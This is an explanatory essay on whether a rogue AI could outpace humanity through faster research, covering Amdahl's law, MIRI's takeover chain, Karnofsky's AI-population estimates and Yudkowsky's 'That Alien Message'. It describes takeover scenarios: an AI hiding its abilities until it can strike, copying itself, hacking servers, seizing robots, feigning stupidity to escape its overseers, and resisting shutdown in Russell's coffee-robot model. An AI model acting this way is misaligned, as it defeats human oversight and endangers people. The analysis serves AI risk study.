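# Why a rogue AI would be a different kind of threat from science-fiction robot armies: research speed and capability gaps

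## The claim and the four steps it depends on

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and that acts against their attempts to stop it. In films, such a system usually fights people with an army of robots it has built or seized, and the outcome depends on firepower and courage. Many people who write about AI safety argue that a capable enough AI would instead win through research. It would make discoveries and invent things so much faster than humanity that the two sides would be badly mismatched long before any physical fight, if one happened at all.

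Stuart Armstrong (2014) wrote in The Conversation's *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines* that the Terminator, the killer robot of the film series, has strength, armour and implacability but lacks the one thing that ought to worry people, extreme intelligence. Armstrong's evidence was that chimpanzees, whose brains are not much smaller than human ones, number a few hundred thousand and use simple wooden tools, while humans number billions and have industry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence*, likewise credits human dominance to brains rather than muscles or teeth.

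The comparison is good evidence that intelligence can matter more than strength, but poor evidence about timing. Humans had roughly their present brains for a couple of hundred thousand years before they had factories, and for most of that time they showed little sign that they would come to dominate the planet. Accumulated knowledge changed that. So the argument about AI is about research speed, which is how fast a group turns questions into working knowledge or technology, counting both the thinking and the testing.

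### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's 2014 book, also titled *Superintelligence*, gave the argument its best-known form. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all kinds of thinking. Bostrom distinguishes three ways of reaching that level, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of anything that exists today. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, so it can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares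 the three to a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

The usual argument for speed starts from hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, a ratio of ten million. Trazzi and Yampolskiy caution that clock speed alone does not determine a processor's performance, and that the brain does far more of its work in parallel. Because the ratio compares only components, it does not measure how fast an AI would think and is at most a reason to expect a large speed advantage.

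One mind running a thousand times faster and a thousand copies of a mind both do a thousand years of thinking in a year, but the faster mind gets further when each thought depends on the one before. If a proof has a hundred stages, each built on the last, most of the thousand copies have nothing to do while one of them finishes stage three. In Grace's example, a person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner. Groups also lose time to communication.

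Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the speedup from dividing a job among more workers. If a share *s* of the job has to happen in sequence and *n* workers split the rest, the job goes 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*) times as fast. With *s* at one tenth, ten thousand workers speed the job up by a factor of just under ten, and a million workers do hardly any better. Forecasts often combine more workers with faster ones. According to The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality*, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes one AI system doing the work of 50,000 coders at 30 times their speed. That equals the output of 1.5 million coders, but work that can't be divided would still go only 30 times as fast.

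Some evidence from human science suggests that adding researchers may do little to speed up progress. One commenter on Grace's guide tallied significant advances from four lists and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists grew. This forum comment doesn't include its data, so it deserves little weight as a measurement, but the disagreement it set off is more useful. The commenter blamed a shortage of attention, because scientists cannot absorb most of what their colleagues produce. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. AI copies that share memories might get around a shortage of attention, but not a shortage of easy discoveries.

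### From thinking to winning

Thinking faster is some distance from taking over the world, and the argument covers that distance in four steps.

| Step | What has to be true | Cases that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Faster thinking | The AI thinks much faster than people, or runs in much greater numbers | Yudkowsky's story of an alien message (speed); Karnofsky's population estimate (numbers) |
| 2. Conversion | The thinking becomes technology or plans that work | Mathematics and code-breaking in 2026; molecular machines; laboratory science |
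| 3. Decisive advantage | The technology or plans put the AI so far ahead that people can no longer prevent a takeover | The Spanish conquests; modern armed forces |
| 4. No interruption | People fail to stop the AI while they still can | Electricity, chips and the off switch |

*The Problem* (2025) summarizes the whole chain. It is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. MIRI starts with an AI equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, and regards this as a minimum. Ten thousand weeks is about 192 years, so MIRI says such an AI would add two hundred years of scientific progress every week.

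The arithmetic supports only a weaker claim, that of two hundred years of *thinking*. MIRI concedes this almost at once, noting that a car that drives a hundred times faster does not get the groceries home a hundred times sooner, because of traffic and the time spent in the shop. These are bottlenecks, the slowest necessary stages of a process, which limit its overall speed however fast the other stages become. By Amdahl's law, if testing takes a tenth of a project's time and thinking takes the rest, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times faster.

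MIRI answers that a fast thinker would test less. Software developers at Google try several designs a day because each trial takes little time or money. Space probe designers cannot do that, so they plan carefully and rely on simulation, calculating how a physical system would behave instead of building and testing it. Every experiment would be slow to a very fast mind, so it could approach every project the way these designers approach a probe. It could also prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, because small things can be tested faster.

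Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds similar proposals in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Kraus accepts that these methods could bring very large speed-ups but doubts they would make something like a microscopic self-replicating factory easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. Thought can probably replace more testing in some fields than in others, which is why the second step has three cases. Mathematics requires no laboratory, molecular design relies on simulation, and much of biology requires waiting for cells to grow.

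Bostrom's term for the third step is "decisive strategic advantage". Benthall (2017), in a rebuttal of Bostrom titled *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives the definition as enough technological advantage "to achieve complete world domination". Defenders of this step usually cite military history. MIRI compares a 21st-century military with an 11th-century one, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare a cavalry regiment of 1825 with modern firepower. Both examples plainly involve a capability gap, meaning a difference in knowledge, technology or planning large enough to affect who wins. But in both, the stronger side already has its weapons. An AI two centuries ahead in knowledge would still have to get things built, at first using other people's factories and suppliers. Kraus's point that intelligence is not the same as power applies most strongly here. Kraus adds that the opposition might include billions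 of other competent AI agents as well as billions of people, and that those agents need not all side with the rogue AI.

The fourth step depends heavily on the second, because people have only as long to notice and respond as the conversion takes, whether that is a week or ten years of visible construction. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI-driven change would come much faster than human institutions are built to handle. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. Kraus lists obstacles it would face, including tighter security at AI companies and biology labs, and cheap language models that continuously read a stronger model's memories and messages for signs of malice. A slow second step would give these obstacles more time to work.

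### Three versions of the threat

Writers who accept the claim do not all have the same event in mind, so an objection that refutes one version may not apply to another.

In the oldest version, which depends almost entirely on the second step, a superintelligence invents an overwhelming technology. Benthall sets out the growth rule behind it as d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. Intelligence *I* rises at a rate equal to the skilled effort that goes into improving it, *O*, divided by the difficulty of improving it further, *R*. Once the AI does the improving, *O* grows along with *I*, and if *R* stays low, each improvement speeds up the next. If *R* climbs as fast as *O*, progress is steady. The system then designs weapons that it can build quickly and cheaply and that overpower every military. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, an AI that they name Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and later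 invents self-replicating factories too small to see.

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that none of this is necessary. He assumes only human-level AI, which can do what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do, and a population of such AIs large enough to rival the human one. He compares them to a planet full of highly skilled humans who set out to bring down civilisation using just the internet. This argument requires no miracle invention, so doubts about microscopic factories do not weaken it. But the AIs would need time to earn money, recruit human allies and secure their own servers, and Karnofsky concedes that the possibility of being unplugged would make things harder for them. This version of the argument therefore depends more on the fourth step.

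In the third version, the AI invents fairly little. It uses a lead in research, mostly in hacking, persuasion and planning, to take over weapons and institutions that people have already built. Armstrong suggests that an AI might gain power by predicting the stock market, breaking into most of the world's computers, or running economies so well that people came to depend on it. The AI could also capture robots. RAND, the American policy research organisation, warns that a single software update could turn millions of robots in circulation over to a hostile AI, though it also thinks that existing security practices, properly applied, could reduce the risk. This version is the closest of the three to the films, and it depends most on what people choose to automate and connect, including armed forces.

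### What an AI could do and what it would try to do

The argument so far concerns ability, but the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have raised an objection about motive. Their 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argues that intelligence, like horns, provides a means to dominate but does not create the drive to do so. Intelligence and the drive to dominate seem linked to humans because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social rank. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

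The standard reply does not assume that an AI has instincts. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent with almost any goal that extends into the future has a reason to keep existing so it can pursue that goal, even if it places no value on its own survival. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, extend this to resources, arguing that a machine whose only aim was to settle a question in pure mathematics could still use the matter and energy that people live on. When LeCun posted the article online, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered with a toy model, recorded in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In Russell's model, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, and its best policy includes pressing a button that switches off a human who might otherwise switch it off.

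Russell's result is sound for the model as he defined it, and LeCun did not dispute the mathematics. LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, which moves the dispute to how well safeguards work. He also said that physics limits even the most intelligent machine, that its size and needs leave it open to physical attack, and that a specialised defensive AI with similar computing power would beat it every time. These last three points are about ability, so they bear on the third and fourth steps whatever one thinks about motives.

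Evidence about whether an AI could take over is partly evidence about whether it would have a motive to try. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Joe Carlsmith observes that the classic argument about motive assumes the AI could take over very easily, by many different paths. Without that assumption, an AI has to weigh the chance of failure. Zador made much the same point when he said that killing humans invites retaliation. Karnofsky sets motive aside by supposing that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them. The cases that follow start from the same supposition and examine only whether such an attempt could succeed.

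## A thought experiment about speed: Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message"

The first of the four steps, faster thinking, is hard to picture because nobody has ever dealt with a mind that runs thousands of times faster than their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes it easier to picture by casting humans as the fast thinkers.

### Humanity in the box

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein, instead of one in a million. One night some of the stars begin to brighten or dim, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. Someone has timed the light so that the changes line up only when seen from Earth. Astronomers record the changes as a string of ones and zeros.

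Within hours people find structure in the message. The bits fall into groups of 32, each consisting of four 8-bit numbers, and after 16,384 bits the message starts roughly repeating itself, which suggests a grid 512 groups wide. The message ends after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits (32 × 512 × 256). After years of analysis, there are two leading theories. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to simple rules. To avoid fooling themselves, the scientists show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224.

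A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits fit small motions in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid, after another ten years, carries information about acceleration, and people have to make major revisions to their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. The grids are frames of a video, and people have worked out much of the physics of another universe from a handful of them.

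Over the following millennia, the video shows tentacled creatures trying to teach humanity the word "rock". People conclude that the senders are not very bright, and that their own universe is a simulation running on the senders' computer. They decide to pretend to be stupid while they plan their escape. A million years later, the aliens explain how to reply. Humans talk them into providing internet access, break into their servers, read some of their physics papers and solve their equivalent of protein folding. Then they order molecules from alien laboratories and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix vials that come in the post. The molecules assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build better machines. All this takes three days of the aliens' time, and they suspect nothing.

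Humanity stands for the AI in this story, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky puts readers inside the computer, where a little incoming data is plenty and the people outside hardly seem to move. This shows why a program confined in this way might not be as harmless as many readers would assume. The story has no battle, and the only physical work happens in the aliens' own laboratories. That work goes smoothly partly because the humans can simulate alien matter well enough to design machines from it. Such simulation might take far more computation in our world.

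The humans have advantages besides speed. The aliens are also less intelligent, and none of them seems to be monitoring the simulated people. Humanity also keeps to one secret plan for half a billion years without a single defector. Yudkowsky attributes the outcome to the humans being smarter as well as faster, so the story can't show how much speed alone would achieve.

### How large the speed advantage could be

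In Yudkowsky's story, three days pass for the aliens while half a billion years pass for the humans, which works out to a ratio of about 60 billion to one. At that rate, the ten years between grids last about five milliseconds for the aliens, so they are sending something like slow-motion video.

Humanity spends most of this time waiting and little of it thinking. By the time the aliens explain how to reply, most people are in frozen storage, and nine geniuses at a time keep watch. Over half a billion years, that adds up to 4.5 billion person-years, about as many as the present world population lives through in seven months. If the story is taken at its word, the plan requires far less thought than the enormous ratio suggests.

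In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a lower figure. They argue that AIs could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, the same speed that MIRI assumes. At that speed, an AI would do about 82 years of thinking in three days and about a week's worth in one minute. Between a committee's monthly meetings, it would have more than 800 years to think. The half billion years in the story would take 50,000 years of real time.

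Yudkowsky and Soares start from the ten-million-to-one ratio between processors and neurons, and suppose that reproducing the effect of one neural firing takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence. That reduces the ratio to 10,000 to one. They consider a thousand operations a generous allowance for the brain's complexity. The allowance covers only how a signal passes along, not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. They say there is no consensus on how many operations that computation takes, but they would be surprised if it required well over a thousand in sequence.

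This is a reasonable argument about what physics permits, but it assumes circuits built for the purpose, so it is little guide to how fast AI runs on the chips companies actually use. Writing speed gives a rough comparison. Someone who drafts a thousand words an hour would, if sped up 10,000 times, draft about 2,800 words a second. Publicly available language models typically produce tens to hundreds of words a second, roughly a hundred to a thousand times as fast as that person at normal speed. This comparison somewhat overstates the models' speed, because many of them write long private notes before they answer, and a quick draft is not a finished piece of work.

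Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats time as an economic resource that allows events to happen one after another, and calls this resource "serial causal depth". Extra researchers are a poor substitute for it, and he notes that Intel did not hire twice as many researchers to get new chips twice as fast. Computers have a very large amount of this resource. A human conversation with one remark every five seconds for 150,000 years would contain about 10¹² remarks. A single processor in 2013 performed about 10¹⁴ operations in a day, although each was far simpler than a remark.

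Yudkowsky considers two objections. One is that the first AI to matter might need so much of the world's computing power that it ran slowly and could not easily be sped up. He grants that this could happen, and adds that such an AI would have more to gain from improving its own methods. The other is that fast thought may be useless without fast instruments. He concedes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time, and particle physicists for accelerators. He also notes that most laboratories close overnight so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that tired brains slow most fields more than equipment does. But that evidence describes laboratories as they run now. If researchers never slept and thought ten thousand times faster, their equipment would soon become the bottleneck, and Yudkowsky accepts that new instruments take much longer to build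 than new software.

Yudkowsky prefers to picture an entire fast-thinking civilisation shut in a box with slow internet access, trying to get faster tools as soon as it can. In a footnote he imagines an AI that takes over the world in four days and complains that it had to wait twenty thousand subjective years for its proteins to arrive by post. Such an AI would think nearly two million times as fast as a human. But he doubts that faster hardware would be a key continuing cause of an AI's growth, and expects better algorithms to matter more.

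### What three frames of a falling apple can show

Yudkowsky also wrote the story to make a point about evidence. He had met people who argued that there must be a limit to how much anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees, and writes that each additional bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability.

Suppose each remaining hypothesis predicts with certainty whether the next bit will be a 1 or a 0, and those that predict a 1 have a combined probability of *p*. A 1 then arrives with probability *p* and eliminates hypotheses with a combined probability of 1 − *p*. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − *p* and eliminates hypotheses with a combined probability of *p*. The average probability eliminated is *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p*, or 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of one half when *p* is one half.

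Each bit can halve the number of remaining possibilities, so twenty bits can single out one in a million. One frame of high-definition webcam video holds about 50 million bits before compression. Yudkowsky's standard for using data efficiently is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives the simpler ones more weight, and updates on the data. No real machine could carry it out, because it requires unlimited computation. He argues that even Einstein used data very inefficiently by this standard, and so do the physicists in the story, who have ten years per frame.

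He illustrates this by claiming that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. The third frame matters because it takes at least three positions to reveal an acceleration. He adds that the superintelligence might even guess the theory from the first frame, if it could see how a blade of grass bends. The claim about the apple has attracted more argument than the story itself.

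In a 2023 essay replying to Yudkowsky, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that it could not. titotal grants that an AI could learn a great deal from the first few frames of video. From two frames of a slightly rotating apple, it could work out that there are objects and that they occupy three dimensions, because the middle of the apple shifts more than its edges and some markings disappear on one side while others appear on the opposite side. A third frame suggests acceleration. After that, additional frames quickly become less informative, and frame 2,001 of a falling apple contains almost nothing new.

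The frames also lack the evidence that matters. In Newton's theory every mass attracts every other, but a video of two apples falling side by side shows them moving in parallel, not towards each other. If anything this counts against Newton, for a viewer who has never heard of the Earth. The attraction between the apples is real but hopelessly small. For two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, it is

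*F* = *Gm*²/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons,

which gives each apple an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. In ten seconds each would move about 1.3 nanometres, the width of a dozen or so atoms. titotal's printed acceleration is more than ten times too low, and the essay therefore has the apples taking five days to collide in empty space when the answer is nearer 1.2. The slip makes no difference to the argument. If one pixel covers half a millimetre, 1.3 nanometres is less than a three-hundred-thousandth of a pixel. Three frames of ordinary video last only a fifteenth of a second, during which the apples would approach each other by much less than the width of an atom. A gentle breeze, by titotal's estimate, pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the force in question.

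Many other theories fit the same frames. The camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them. To prefer Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that an unseen object exists, some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. To learn that gravity weakens with the square of distance, it would have to compare gravity at different distances, and over a one-metre fall the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is even harder. The classic evidence was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds (about a two-thousandth of a degree) as it grazes the sun. Astronomers needed good telescopes, a long run of records and an eclipse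 to measure these.

titotal's general point is that a deduction needs observations that isolate the right variable. Henry Cavendish managed to measure the attraction between metal balls in the eighteenth century, but only with a delicate balance built for the job and shielded from every draught. A photograph taken with the lens cap on tells the viewer nothing, however many megapixels it has. titotal had also played a trick on readers who tried to find relativity in the essay's own pictures of an apple and some grass. Both were computer graphics, and the software behind them contained neither theory of gravity.

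Yudkowsky already allows for this in his account of the limit, where he says that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The dispute is over how strongly a few frames are correlated with the deep laws of physics. Some readers who commented on the essay thought the correlation might be enough. They argued that the equations of general relativity are short and might fit into less than a kilobyte, while an image holds megabytes. To a mind very familiar with curved geometry, Einstein's theory might seem no more complicated than Newton's. With unlimited computation, such a mind could run through the simple candidate laws and check which of them would produce a world containing apples, grass and someone with a camera.

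This defence is stronger as a claim about ideal reasoning than as one about any machine. A hypothesis has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the physical laws, and those extra details may take far longer to describe than the laws, as another commenter pointed out. A reasoner that prefers simplicity could then settle on the wrong laws because they made the rest of the description shorter. Read strictly, Yudkowsky's sentence claims only that relativity would be among the hypotheses considered. It probably could be, since physicists can write down many theories that no observation yet supports. But titotal is right that a theory becomes useful only once there is reason to believe it.

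In the story, the humans get the aliens' published physics before they design anything, so the takeover doesn't depend on the apple. They also learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did. titotal concedes that a real AI would not be "anywhere near as constrained" as one that has seen two or three frames, and that an AI given the same experimental results as human physicists could work out the laws far faster than they did. The practical question, then, is how much theory a fast thinker could draw from existing measurements.

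### The 1911 test

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed testing this by training an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would count success as proof of artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human thinking abilities.

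The 1911 cutoff gives the AI a fair amount to work with. By then astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for half a century, special relativity was six years old, and Einstein had published his first attempts to extend it to gravity. One of his starting points was that a person in a closed lift cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration, the same idea as in titotal's spaceship example. The AI would still have to come up with the idea of curved spacetime and the equations that govern it.

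No model has yet passed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Nature*, reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900. He described physical effects to it, such as light knocking electrons out of metal, and gave it the lift thought experiment. It once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which comes close to the idea of light quanta. Most of the time it failed, and largely imitated the phrasing of its sources.

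This is weak evidence about what the best AI could do, because models trained on old text are small by current standards and trained on little text. *Introducing talkie* describes one with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931. It was the largest of its kind when it was released in April 2026, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Editors' Choice* (2026). A smaller model with a 1913 cutoff, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), does about as well on a set of school science questions as GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. Misdated documents can also let later information into the training text. Zhang reports that the pre-1931 model sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s.

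Telling a modern model to forget what came later does not reliably work, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a modern model can lean on memory. The researchers gave a model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations, three from the history of science and two invented, and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the real names left in, but 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers disguised the names. Relativity was the exception, at 100% throughout, because the model could recognise Einstein's formula from its algebra. The experiment was small, with sixty trials in each condition and a single model, but it is a good reason not to credit an AI with discovering relativity if it has ever read about it.

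Some researchers think larger models would fail as well. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that Einstein had very little data, so he cannot have found general relativity by generalising from many examples. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, accepts that a language model could probably derive the consequences of Einstein's premises if it were given them. But inventing the premises takes abduction, the forming of a new explanatory hypothesis, and Zahavy thinks such models are structurally unable to do this. Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite lesson, that if Einstein could find the theory with so little data, a better thinker could get much further with the data already available.

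A study of simulated planets gives Zahavy's side some support. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on many artificial solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law, then checked what law it had learned. Zhang reports that it came up with a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, the lead author, Keyon Vafa, says the team asked only whether AI had so far progressed from making good predictions to understanding the world, not whether it could. The result shows that a model can predict accurately while getting the physics wrong, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit.

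A proposal called *The Einstein Test* would make the 1911 idea harder to game. Developers would first hand over the design of their system and its training procedure. An expert committee would then choose a historical breakthrough and supply everything known up to that point and nothing from afterwards. Since the developers would not know the breakthrough in advance, they could not prepare the system for it.

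A rogue AI would face no such handicap, because it could read everything physicists have published since 1911. In November 2026 the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, working with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, put forward a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026), in *挑戰物理學百年難題！史丹佛學者攜手GPT-6 Astra提出量子重力新理論*, reports that the theory avoids some of the infinities that have long been a problem in the field and yields results about black holes that agree with established theory. An AI would do physics much more like this than by watching an apple through a webcam. But titotal's objection still applies at the last stage, because no amount of thought can show which theory of quantum gravity is true without an observation that distinguishes between them.

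## A thought experiment about numbers: Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI workers

In his post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that human-level AIs would exist in huge numbers almost as soon as the first one did. Developing such an AI takes far more computing power than running it, much as Microsoft spent far more on developing Windows than it costs to run it on one computer. A company that has just trained the AI therefore already has the machines to run a great many copies.

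### From one training run to a population

Karnofsky takes his figures from the "biological anchors" report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI of this kind and to run it. He assumes that the AI arrives around 2036, that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the training cost by the running cost shows how long one copy could run on the same amount of computation:

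10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years.

That would be 317 million copies running simultaneously for a year. Karnofsky points out that several hundred million AI workers would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google and over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. They would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about five billion.

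The figure of 317 million copies understates how much work they could do, because a copy can run all year. That is nearly 8,800 hours, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee, so the copies would work as many hours as 1.4 billion people. The calculation also leaves out how long training lasts. If the company trained the AI in 100 days, its machines could run about 1.2 billion copies at once for as long as it kept them on.

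The number of copies depends on the ratio of training compute to running compute, and Karnofsky's ratio is a guess. Going by the numbers in Forethought's paper, his training run is about 50,000 times the size of GPT-4's and about five times the largest run that Forethought thinks possible before electricity supplies become a limit. Suppose instead that human-level AI arrives after a run of 10²⁸ operations, and that each copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second because it reasons at length before it acts. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹³ seconds of running time, or 317,000 copies for a year, which is the workforce of one very large company and a thousandth of Karnofsky's population.

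Running costs could well rise in this way, because developers can improve an AI by letting it compute for longer on each task, as well as by using more computation to train it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if each task takes a hundred times as much computation, a company can run only one hundredth as many copies. The first human-level AIs might then be expensive to run and slower than people, and the company would have less profit to rent machines for more copies.

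One reader who commented on Karnofsky's post checked the ratio against the way developers train language models. If a company spends as much on running a model as it spent on training it, the model produces as much text as it trained on, give or take a factor of ten. This persuaded the reader of Karnofsky's idea, but they expected the number of AI workers to level off once developers ran short of training text.

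With numbers filled in, the rule gives a far smaller workforce than Karnofsky's. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), an estimate on a personal website, allows each full-time AI worker 57.6 million tokens a month, which is 100 tokens a second for 160 hours. If a model had trained on 15 trillion tokens, the compute used to train it could run about 22,000 years of such work, less than a ten-thousandth of what Karnofsky's figures imply. To reach his ratio at this output rate, developers would need about 10¹⁸ training tokens, nearly all of them written by AIs. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because no person writes 100 tokens a second. If an AI needed only a million tokens for a month's work, the same compute would support almost 60 times as many workers.

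### Counting copies on the hardware that exists

AI companies own or rent much more hardware than they use for any single training run, so it makes more sense to count the copies that all their hardware could run. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI alone could run tens of millions of "digital workers", though only on the narrow set of tasks that AI could do at the time. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, calls it a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation.

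The personal website's estimate, from March 2026, is only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide. One of its methods starts from revenue instead of chips. AI providers were taking in about $90 billion a year, and *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* calculates how many full-time AI workers that would pay for at current token prices, which implies a wage of about $1,100 a month. Both estimates are rough and depend heavily on how much output counts as one worker, but both put the number in the millions at least.

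It is also rising quickly. Forethought calculated in 2025 that the AI population could grow 25-fold a year, because the hardware available for running AI was growing 2.5-fold and its efficiency tenfold. Newer figures suggest growth at least as fast. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with such spending growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Some of that money goes to training and experiments, so multiplying the price and spending trends would not give the growth of the AI population.

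If the number of workers grows 25-fold a year, 6.8 million become more than four billion in two years, but with only early-2026 ability. Each price trend tracks the price of a fixed level of performance, and the first AI that can do everything a skilled remote worker can will probably be among the most expensive models of its day. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions are therefore plausible within a year or two of the first human-level AI, but less likely on the day it finishes training.

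### AIs that improve AI

Karnofsky gives two ways the population could grow from there. The AIs could earn money and rent more hardware, or they could research how to use computing power more efficiently, so that the same hardware would run more of them. The research route is a feedback loop. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* traces the idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion".

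Returns to research determine whether such a loop speeds up or fades. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement and the one after that even less, progress surges briefly and then slows. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance, many times in a row. Forethought finds that doubling research effort has generally more than doubled performance in several areas of software, and puts the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

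Forethought imagines starting with 100,000 AI researchers of expert human level. At 25-fold growth a year, they would outnumber the world's ten million or so human researchers in less than a year and a half, and the entire human population after three and a half. In Forethought's conservative scenario, which has no feedback loop, AI research effort still grows ten million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. In its aggressive scenario, which includes the loop, the growth is about a hundred trillion-fold. Forethought estimates that a 600-fold increase in total research effort would fit a century of technological progress into a decade, even allowing for discoveries getting harder and researchers duplicating each other's work.

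To allow for experiments and equipment also, Forethought raises the requirement to 10,000-fold. This is the weakest part of the estimate, because it assumes that enough extra thinking will always make up for a shortage of experiments. Forethought argues that AI researchers could reuse old data and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing and analysing the most useful experiments. That would help a great deal in some fields, but not obviously in AI research itself, where an experiment usually means training a model, which uses the same scarce chips that run the AI researchers.

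Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is close to zero, the inputs are like engines and car bodies, and a factory with a thousand engines and ten bodies can make only ten cars. If σ is well above one, plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ for computing power and researchers' labour at AI companies. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so AIs doing research could speed up progress without more chips. An alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AIs, puts σ at about zero. The data are limited, and the answer depends on whether progress requires experiments at full scale.

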